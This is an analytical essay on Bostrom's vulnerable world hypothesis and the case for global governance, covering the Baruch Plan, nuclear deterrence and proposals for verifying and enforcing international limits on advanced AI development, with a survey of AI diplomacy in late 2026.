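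For firms, the most promising answer is to change their incentives by law, but this is harder when the harm is diffuse. A participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable, as car and chemical makers had done. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. A jury held Ford liable, but only after people had died, and in that case it was clear which company had made the car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. In a Type-2b disaster, thousands of firms would each contribute slightly to the harm, so a court would struggle to say which of them had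 caused it.

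## Why does Bostrom turn to global governance, and is the argument sound?

Nobody can reliably penalize a great power for recklessness the way courts and legislatures can penalize a firm. Bostrom argues that civilization will not be safe from Type-2a vulnerabilities in general until somebody can. He argues mainly by elimination, going through the other ways of keeping a dangerous technology from causing a catastrophe and finding each too weak.

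### Why the alternatives fall short

Giving up technological progress would prevent new vulnerabilities, but people everywhere would have to stop inventing things. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself ruin humanity's prospects. He does favour abandoning particularly dangerous lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but also make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs.

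Bostrom also supports "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order matters even if every possible technology will exist eventually. If a new weapon creates a significant risk every month until a defence exists, developing the defence a month sooner avoids a month of that risk. But if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances, this policy only delays the danger.

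Another possibility is to change what governments want, so that rival powers come to regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, yet within a few decades of the last, neither feared an attack by the other. But this change followed Germany's total defeat and took place under American military protection, conditions that diplomats cannot arrange at will. Bostrom expects changes in attitude to be useful alongside other measures, but not to replace them.

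One state's caution may not help much, because its rival can still go ahead. Research into risks helps only if somebody acts on the results, and publishing them can spread dangerous knowledge.

Domestic surveillance, Bostrom's main remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities, does not solve the problem either. A government that can stop every crime within its borders can still launch a first strike. Bostrom suspects that surveillance could even make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom finds it equally plausible that its overall effect would be harmful without a reliable way to settle international disputes.

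These objections show that no single alternative is enough, but several together might be. Suppose three measures each independently stop half of all Type-2a dangers, so that together they stop seven out of eight. The chance of at least one disaster is then 12.5 per cent if only one such danger ever arises, but 74 per cent if ten do. The case for something stronger therefore depends on how many dangerous technologies lie ahead, which nobody knows.

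### What would the authority do?

Bostrom wants a capacity to solve the most serious coordination problems between states, even when the states have strong incentives to break an agreement or not to sign it. With that capacity, he writes, the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial": forbid every state to use the technology destructively. A global authority could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons, and its inspectors could be as intrusive as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilt them. The same approach would apply if biological weapons, swarms of killer drones, AI or some other technology created similar incentives.

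Alternatively, the authority could keep nuclear weapons in case a state broke the ban. Disarmament makes cheating more rewarding. Ten extra secret warheads hardly matter when two states have 5,000 each, but ten could be enough to coerce the world if every other state has none, unless the authority can retaliate.

The global governance capacity Bostrom has in mind is powerful but narrow. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate races to develop other dangerous technologies. It would also have to manage the worst tragedies of the commons, in which many actors together ruin something they all depend on. It would not have to make states cooperate on the many issues where failure would be less disastrous.

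Global governance would not require a world government either. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He adds that the hypothesis alone does not require global governance to work by fully legitimate means, though legitimacy may be desirable for other reasons.

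This argument gives Bostrom one reason to favour stronger global governance, but he does not conclude that such governance would be desirable overall. He says the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He writes little about the difficulties of creating such governance and almost nothing about its possible harms, and he warns readers not to infer from this that the objections are weak.

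### Why not wait for the danger to appear?

Someone who accepts the argument so far might still prefer to wait until a specific vulnerability is identified. Bostrom's answer begins with the Cold War. Both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the risk by scrapping most of their weapons. This would apparently have saved a lot of money too, since the United States alone spent about $9.3 trillion on nuclear arms, in 2018 dollars. Yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

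Nuclear weapons are a less clear example of failed cooperation than they seem. Bostrom notes that they may have saved money overall by reducing spending on conventional forces. Many strategists also believed that they prevented war, in which case keeping them was not simply a failure to cooperate.

Bostrom calls the hope that governments would try harder if the danger were greater "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A more dangerous technology might also give states stronger reasons to cheat, as one that made a first strike safe would. Governments have had mixed results with other global problems, dealing successfully with the destruction of the ozone layer but making much less progress on climate change.

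Even if most countries were willing to act, governments would need time to explain the problem, answer objections, negotiate terms and build institutions, while domestic opponents or a few reluctant states held up the process. The time between the discovery of a danger and the last chance to contain it could be shorter than this process would take. Bostrom points out that it could even be negative, if people denied the danger or if explaining it publicly would reveal how to cause it.

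It is also easier to agree on rules early, before anyone knows who is ahead. In the earlier example of a safe strike, the attacker loses 5 and the victim loses 100. Suppose that a strike is certain unless the two states agree on a ban, and that neither knows which of them will be able to strike first. Each expects to lose 52.5, so each should accept any ban under which it loses less than that. Once one of them knows that it will be first, it will accept only a ban under which it loses less than 5.

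### Can retaliation do the job instead?

Secure retaliation calmed the nuclear rivalry in the 1960s. The superpowers achieved it by hiding and protecting their weapons, without handing power to anyone. This is the most important historical objection to Bostrom's conclusion, because states have already escaped something like a Type-2a vulnerability while remaining in the semi-anarchic default condition.

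Bostrom does not list this kind of escape as a separate remedy, though submarines could count as a protective technology. In his safe first strike scenario, he assumes that this escape is unavailable, and something like global governance may indeed be the only solution there. But the scenario does not show how often a real technology would leave states so exposed.

Secure retaliation helps with some Type-2a dangers but not others.

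| Danger | Does secure retaliation help? |
|---|---|
| A strike made out of fear | Yes, because striking first no longer brings safety |
| An attack for gain | Yes, if the punishment outweighs the gain |
| An attack that nobody can trace | Very little, because the victim does not know whom to punish |
| A gamble such as Castle Bravissimo | No, because the gambler already faces ruin if it goes wrong |

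An engineered disease is a plausible example of the third danger, and a race to launch an unsafe superintelligence would be an example of the fourth. Nuclear history is therefore a poor guide to either danger. A purely technical solution to the gambles would have to make the technology itself safer, and states might not wait for that.

Deterrence also takes time to build. After the first Soviet nuclear test, it took about fifteen years before both sides could reasonably count on being able to retaliate. Nuclear weapons then made the rivalry stable, but a war could still start by accident. The global authority Bostrom proposes would largely remove that danger if it succeeded in abolishing the weapons. The ability to retaliate can therefore remove the temptation to strike without global governance, but there is still a strong case for governance as protection against accidents.

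### Who would create the authority?

Bostrom defines global governance as a reliable ability to solve the hardest coordination problems, so almost by definition it would solve this one. The difficult question is whether states can create it. If two governments cannot trust each other enough to give up their weapons, it is not obvious why they would trust an institution that could take those weapons away.

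States would have to agree at the same time, but Bostrom observes that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states were willing to join 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all nine would be willing at once only 39 per cent of the time. In reality their decisions would influence one another, so the chance could be higher or lower. A few states could start without the rest, but this would be risky if those outside kept weapons that could disarm the members.

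The transition is dangerous even if every state signs the agreement. A state that dismantles its weapons a month before its rival is defenceless for that month. The two could disarm in small steps and verify each one, but the last steps would still be the hardest, because a few hidden warheads matter most when few others remain.

The proposal is not circular, because states can sometimes solve a problem in advance that they could not solve in a crisis, and Bostrom wants them to use periods of relative peace to build better ways of resolving disputes. But the difficulty of creating an authority able to disarm the great powers weakens his argument by elimination. He rejects giving up technology partly because it is unrealistic, and rejects changes in attitude partly because they are hard to bring about. By the same standard, such an authority also looks doubtful. Even if it is the only remedy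 that would work against every danger, it may be less likely to happen than several weaker ones.

### Could a bid for dominance start the war?

The superpower option avoids the need for unanimous agreement. Bostrom notes that one state could probably impose a solution faster than many could negotiate one, and that if a state is strong enough to do this, a weak or latent form of global governance already exists. But this describes a world in which one state is already dominant, and the dangerous period comes earlier, while rivals can still prevent that dominance.

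The attempt to end the danger of a first strike could provoke one, because a state that expects to fall permanently under another's control has a motive for preventive war. Suppose the state considers domination 40 per cent as bad as nuclear war and thinks domination is certain unless it attacks. If an attack would prevent domination, the state should accept up to a 40 per cent risk that the attack will lead to nuclear war.

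A state that gained dominance gradually might frighten its rivals less, and one that already had a secure lead could extend it without giving them a good moment to attack. Even then, the state might not use its power as Bostrom hopes. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

An authority that all the great powers controlled jointly would be less threatening. But if each power could veto its decisions, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can, the authority could not stop any of them from preparing a first strike. Without vetoes, each power would have to fear that the others might turn the authority's inspectors and weapons against it.

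### What if the authority goes wrong?

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If an extreme ideology or a special interest group captured it, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A world government would also be remote from the people it governed, who might consider it illegitimate, and it could become bureaucratic and unresponsive. He adds in a note that global governance could increase some vulnerabilities, for example if more powerful leaders were more prone to foolish decisions.

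Competition between states now helps keep bad governments from lasting forever. A post on the economics site Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian regimes depend on finding loyal successors, but that keeping up with freer rivals forces them to expose those successors to outside influences that weaken their faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so the post concludes that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government". Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a bad world government by emigrating, as they can with a national one.

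The economist Robin Hanson fears stagnation as well as tyranny. In his Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a world government might rot, destroy civilization or forbid people to settle other planets. Existing forms of government seem to him too incompetent to run the world for long. He sees a greater danger in a competent world government with bad goals, which could suppress rivals while its culture drifted comfortably towards extinction.

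In the comments on another Overcoming Bias post, readers debated Hanson's similar fear that a world government might lead humanity into collective suicide. One reader assumed that a world government's annual risk of destroying itself would equal a person's annual risk of suicide, about 13 in 100,000. It would then have a 98.7 per cent chance of surviving for a century but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Nothing supports treating a government like a person, but the assumed risk is low compared with that of war. Even odds of nuclear war over the superpowers' 42 years of nuclear rivalry would mean an annual risk about 120 times higher. Another reader objected that wars between states are the main cause of mass destruction, so a world government would reduce the danger. That is a good answer to the fear of collective suicide, though not to the fear of permanent tyranny.

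How much weight the risk of tyranny deserves depends on the disaster it is compared with. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of civilizational devastation this century, and a world authority would reduce it to 2 per cent but bring a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The authority is worthwhile if tyranny is less than 1.6 times as bad as devastation. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which humanity could recover within a few generations, and permanent tyranny could easily be more than 1.6 times as bad as one of those. If the alternative were extinction, many people would choose the authority.

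Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes global governance harder to justify, because a remedy that can fail permanently is a bad way to prevent a disaster that may be temporary. The case for global governance is stronger against technologies that could kill everyone than against a nuclear war that most of humanity would survive.

Even partial capture can be harmful. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that any institution could act for humanity as a whole, because the world consists of unequal states with different interests. They warn that measures to protect the species might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". This warning applies directly to the superpower option, in which a dominant state would decide which technologies were too dangerous for others and would have an obvious reason to exempt its own.

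Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry partly misunderstand Bostrom, because his measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. This is a fair account of Bostrom's intention, but it leaves open who would measure the threat and who would make a dominant power give up its special authority once the threat had passed.

### Which objections concern surveillance?

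Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper is about a different remedy, the "High-tech Panopticon" he imagines for stopping a Type-1 disaster. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor the recordings and alert "freedom officers" to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom says the tag's name is deliberately Orwellian, as a reminder of how such a system could be used.

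Nielsen writes that people should be "extremely hesitant" to accept such a regime and suspects that there are alternatives. He attributes most of the trouble with Bostrom's proposal to surveillance rather than global governance. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while still detecting catastrophic threats. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have had little outside oversight, since that leaves obvious room for improvement. For Type-2a, such a system could help only indirectly, for example by letting inspectors verify an arms treaty without seeing unrelated secrets.

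In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticize the study of existential risk more broadly. They worry that an authoritarian state could take over Bostrom's surveillance system, which they call "a solution that some may find appealing and others appalling". Their deeper objection is that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars should not decide which risks everyone else must accept. They want the public to deliberate about these choices. This objection also applies to Type-2a, because an authority with nuclear weapons would impose serious risks on people who had not agreed to them. A defender of Bostrom could reply that the present system already does this, since most people have no say in whether a nuclear power goes to war.

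Inspections to prevent a first strike would usually be less intrusive than the Panopticon. Inspectors would need access to military bases, laboratories and factories, but would not have to watch every citizen. The difference would shrink if a state could secretly build the decisive weapon with ordinary equipment.

Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) responded to an early version of Bostrom's 2019 paper. Hanson doubted that individuals and small groups were becoming more able to cause mass destruction, and had seen no data showing such a trend. His doubt challenges the case for Type-1 vulnerabilities, but it has little bearing on states, whose destructive power clearly grew enormously in the twentieth century.

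Hanson's other objections do apply to Type-2a. He argues that research has found both many benefits and many problems with more governance, so anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits should also look for unfamiliar harms. He cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme examples are a poor basis for general rules. It is hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more governance would prevent against one that it would cause. Hanson also worries that existing institutions respond especially badly to extreme scenarios. He suggests making it a priority to improve how governance works, so that people can gain its benefits with fewer of its harms, and does not conclude that governance should stay weak.

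Bostrom's defenders say that such critics often attribute too much to him. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one commenter insists that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in a narrow case, a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. This understates Bostrom's claim, since he says more generally that extremely effective policing may be necessary to stabilize a Type-1 vulnerability. But he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

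Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's paper is more than a thought experiment. They point out that he published it in a policy journal and then promoted its ideas in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views, on Sam Harris's podcast and in the magazine *Aeon*. The paper gives some support to both readings. Bostrom recommends starting with modest measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories, but he also says that fundamental changes in policing and global governance may be the only way to achieve general protection.

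### Bans and maps

Cremer and Kemp also think scholars like Bostrom dismiss bans too quickly. If much of the danger comes from new technologies, they ask, why not stop the dangerous ones? They doubt that governments could reliably tell years in advance which technologies to speed up and which to slow down, or that doing so would be easier than a simple ban. Their example of a ban concerns weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty prohibited the hostile use of such techniques, and it seems to have curtailed further research.

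This criticism applies more to some of the field than to the 2019 paper, which supports strengthening the treaty against biological weapons and rejects only a general halt to technological development. The weather treaty still shows that states can give up a military technology without a world government. It is weaker evidence about a safe first strike because, as with CFCs, giving up the technology did not leave a state vulnerable to its rivals.

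Ćirković would start even earlier, by mapping possible technologies before they are invented. Engineers build new technologies from existing ones in steps that they can usually explain, rather than drawing them at random as Bostrom's urn suggests. Ćirković therefore proposes a map like the "tech trees" in strategy games, showing what each invention requires and what it leads to. People could then identify the black balls and avoid inventing them. Ćirković compares this to a car breakdown, where the owner asks a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together instead of replacing every part or monitoring them all continuously.

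Ćirković offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's policies and admits that it could count as a form of risk assessment, which Bostrom already recommends. Researchers have made partial maps for particular industries, including aerospace and mining. A complete map would be much harder to make, since the most dangerous inventions may depend on science that nobody yet understands. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, and that sceptics should have to prove that the map cannot work. But for policy, the burden of proof should fall on the map's supporters, because governments would need evidence that it included the most important dangers before relying on it.

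For Type-2a, a good map could give states time to agree on a ban before any of them was close to the weapon. It would also show every government where to look for the weapon. Nielsen suggests that merely naming a dangerous technology can help bring it about, and thinks early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became leading AI companies. A government that saw a route to a safe first strike on the map would have to wonder whether its rivals were already pursuing it.

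## Could such governance be built for AI?

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if other countries would accept an international authority with control over atomic energy. This offer, the Baruch Plan, is the closest precedent for the kind of authority Bostrom describes. Rendall and colleagues report that several writers now propose something similar for AI, either an international agency to regulate it or a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research.

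### The Baruch Plan

The plan grew out of a report that Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the US State Department. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the consultants assumed inspections alone could not keep countries from making bombs. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon, while countries kept their power stations and ordinary research. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would inherit them all if the system collapsed.

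Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress would accept him, made the proposal tougher and presented it to a UN commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a monopoly would simplify inspection. If dangerous work were legal only for the authority, inspectors who found anyone else doing it would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful. Baruch expected a country starting from nothing to need several years to build a bomb, but thought one that seized a plant from the authority might need only 12 months. He therefore wanted fast punishment that no great power could veto.

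Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order of steps.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | All states ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once the control system works | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Punishment | No great power can veto it | Each state punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto stays |

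According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, Gromyko wanted states to consider how to enforce the ban only after it had taken effect. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

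Each government wanted the other to give up its protection first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how advanced its research was or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both facts before the United States gave up anything. Suppose the plan had five stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of leading to the next. The Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium in the first stage, but there would have been only a 41 per cent chance of reaching the fifth, when the United States would have given up its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project.

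Inspection was also dangerous because inspectors would have learned where to aim an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information to feel safe without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Soviet fear of an attack had some basis. In 1949 George Eliot, a prominent American military analyst, called for an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. The US government never adopted the idea.

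A fairer order of steps would probably not have won Stalin over. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals in November 1946. A few weeks earlier, a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The change could have been a step towards compromise, but it also made the Soviet case look better in public. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

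American support was weak too. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years and saw it as a source of diplomatic power, so they had little reason to trade it away. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think better policymaking would not have saved the plan, though very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin dying earlier or a more equal balance of power. With more equal power, it would have been easier to find a bargain that required the same of both sides. There is more hope for AI in this respect, since the United States and China both have advanced AI, whereas only the United States had the bomb in 1946.

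Most of the other differences Zaidi and Dafoe list make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, it is already valuable throughout the economy, and its dangers are harder to picture than those of a weapon that had just destroyed two cities. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can reliably retaliate, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. They warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case, but the episode is evidence that a government can make a radical proposal its official policy within a year of a shock, and that its support for it can fade just as fast.

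### Agreements that succeeded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, is the usual example of successful global cooperation. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) finds that cutting these chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. Restraint was therefore its best choice whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. The Kyoto Protocol achieved only modest progress on greenhouse gases, and Sunstein attributes much of the contrast to the United States judging its self-interest differently in the two cases.

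The treaty then changed other countries' incentives. It set hard limits that tightened over time and restricted trade in the chemicals, penalizing countries that stayed outside. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports the economist Scott Barrett's view that the treaty has lessons for climate negotiators. The OECD counts the treaty's financing and compliance procedures among its main innovations.

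An AI agreement could copy the trade restrictions by allowing members to sell advanced chips only to one another. But Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The United States, for example, has repeatedly loosened its own chip export controls, including by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so Chinese leaders might doubt that a stricter ban would last. They might also want the chips enough to give something in return.

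Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison because it involved rivals who feared each other. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, describes the SALT agreements of the 1970s as a partial success. They did little to reduce existing arsenals but prepared the way for later treaties that did. They were easier to reach than the Baruch Plan because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without sending inspectors onto its territory, and because a few hidden missiles would not have let either side escape retaliation. Neither condition clearly holds for AI, since satellites cannot detect software and a small secret project might bring a large advantage.

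### Making restraint visible

To remove the incentive behind a Type-2a race, an AI agreement would have to let each state see that its rivals were holding back. It would also have to make a sudden dash for superintelligence too slow or costly to be worthwhile, and give the state that came second a share of the gains.

Verification would probably begin with chips, because developers need huge numbers of specialized chips to train the most advanced models and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check a random sample to see whether the chips were in the data centres their owners had declared. If a country had a million registered chips and diverted 10,000 of them to a secret project, inspectors who looked for 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

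They would also need to know what the remaining chips were doing, since the same data centre can run an ordinary chatbot or train a dangerous new model. Chips could keep a record of their work that the owner could not alter, and inspectors could repeat small parts of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. Tan suggests combining this hardware monitoring with compulsory safety audits by independent experts.

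Better algorithms would gradually weaken these checks. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the secret project that needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 after two years. Inspectors sampling 300 chips, as before, would then find a missing one only 28 per cent of the time. They could check more chips, but in the end the project might run on hardware that nobody had registered.

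Finding a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. Suppose a secret project takes 12 months, inspectors discover it after four, and the rival needs another six to stop it or catch up. The cheater gains nothing, because the rival is ready by month ten. If better algorithms shorten the project to eight months, the cheater finishes two months before the rival is ready.

The Soviet objection to inspectors would apply to AI too. A complete register of data centres would give a state considering sabotage a list of targets, and inspectors might steal valuable models. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether states would accept the monitoring an agreement would require.

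Monitoring can cause the race it is meant to prevent. Tan argues that reliable inspections would calm rivals as long as both were far from AGI, because each could work on safety without fearing a surprise. But if inspections showed that one state was about to finish, the other might immediately launch an unsafe system to avoid losing. An agreement would therefore be safer if it stopped both states well before that point instead of only monitoring their progress.

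### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan proposes two ways to make launching first less attractive. The first would require developers to deposit money before launching, which they would lose if they launched without an independent safety certificate. The deposit has to be made beforehand because nobody could collect the money after a global catastrophe. The second is a windfall clause, a treaty provision that would guarantee the loser part of the winner's gains.

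In the earlier example of Tan's model, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and ruin would mean a loss of 10 for each state. A state then does better by launching first than by coming second once the prize is worth more than 2. Tan wants to raise this threshold to 22, so that neither state has reason to launch until launching benefits the two states combined.

| Remedy | Launching first beats coming second when the prize is above |
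|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Deposit of 10 | 12 |
| Deposit of 20 | 22 |
| Loser gets 25 per cent | 4 |
| Loser gets 45.5 per cent | 22 |
| Deposit of 9, and loser gets 25 per cent | 22 |

If *D* is the loss from ruin, *π* the chance that the AI is safe and *I* the cost of launching, the loser's share has to be

(1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*).

This share gets closer to half as the catastrophe gets worse, reaching 49.5 per cent when *D* is 100. A modest share achieves little by itself, as the table shows, but it greatly reduces the deposit needed.

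Tan sets the deposit at twice *D*, which may be too high. In the equations, the developer loses its money only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but Tan describes the developer as losing it after any uncertified launch. A certain loss of 10 deters as much as an even chance of losing 20, so under the rule as described, a deposit of 10 would be enough in this example. Nobody could deposit even that much against global ruin, so deposits are more realistic as a deterrent to smaller disasters, such as the failure of a power grid.

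Sharing the gains from AI is more promising for rival states, because it reduces the fear of losing. But a state with a decisive military lead could refuse to share, and money would be poor compensation for being dominated. A joint project would not depend on a promise to share later, because all the partners would own the AI from the start. The country hosting the computers might still seize them, which is the danger Baruch saw in the authority's nuclear plants.

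### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments discussed AI much more in the autumn of 2026 than before, but the main initiatives contain no binding limits on what states may build.

The United States and China have begun talking to each other about AI. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take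 part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in its November report on the talks that no written statement included this.

Wider efforts have not brought the United States and China into a common agreement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN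 chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

The most concrete measures are American and voluntary. Under an accord signed at the White House in September, six companies agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards.

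| Initiative | Does it bind? | Does it verify? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No, it provides for talks and warnings | No |
| Trump–Xi "joint guardrails" | No, it is a spoken declaration | No |
| Guterres's proposed framework | No, it is a call for negotiations | Not yet, though it proposes independent oversight |
| Paris Call | No, it is a declaration | Only through testing "where appropriate" |
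| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | Partly, through auditors whom the companies hire |

Bostrom's standard is a reliable ability to make states cooperate even against their vital security interests. Nothing in the table comes close to meeting it. Any participant can withdraw without penalty, and China has little reason to trust auditors whom American companies choose and pay.

An assurance game requires less, because each state needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back. The confidence needed rises with the value of the prize. In Tan's example, when the prize is worth 5, a state that could launch first does better to wait if it is more than 30 per cent confident in its rival's restraint. The threshold rises to 60 per cent when the prize is worth 8 and 90 per cent when it is worth 11.

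Declarations can supply only a little of this confidence. Suppose a state begins with even odds that its rival will hold back. A rival that means to keep its word will certainly sign a declaration, but one that plans to race in secret might also sign 90 per cent of the time, since signing has no downside. The signature therefore raises the state's confidence only from 50 to 53 per cent. If inspections that would catch a secret project 80 per cent of the time found nothing, they would raise it from 50 to 83 per cent. That is enough for the state to hold back when the prize is worth 8, but not when it is worth 11. Once the prize is worth more than 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence is enough without penalties or sharing.

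The incident channel could still reduce the risk of retaliation, because a government that loses control of a system could use the channel to tell its rival that the resulting cyberattack was an accident. The two countries could also use the dialogue to negotiate inspections. Public opinion gives American leaders some room to do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that such support may not survive a quarrel over secrecy or security.

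States could cooperate on safety research before they trust each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share methods for preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In Tan's example, if shared research raised the chance that either side's AI was safe from 50 to 90 per cent, the range of prizes for which a state would launch at an expected loss would shrink from 10 to about 1.1. The states would still race, but far fewer of their launches would be at an expected loss.
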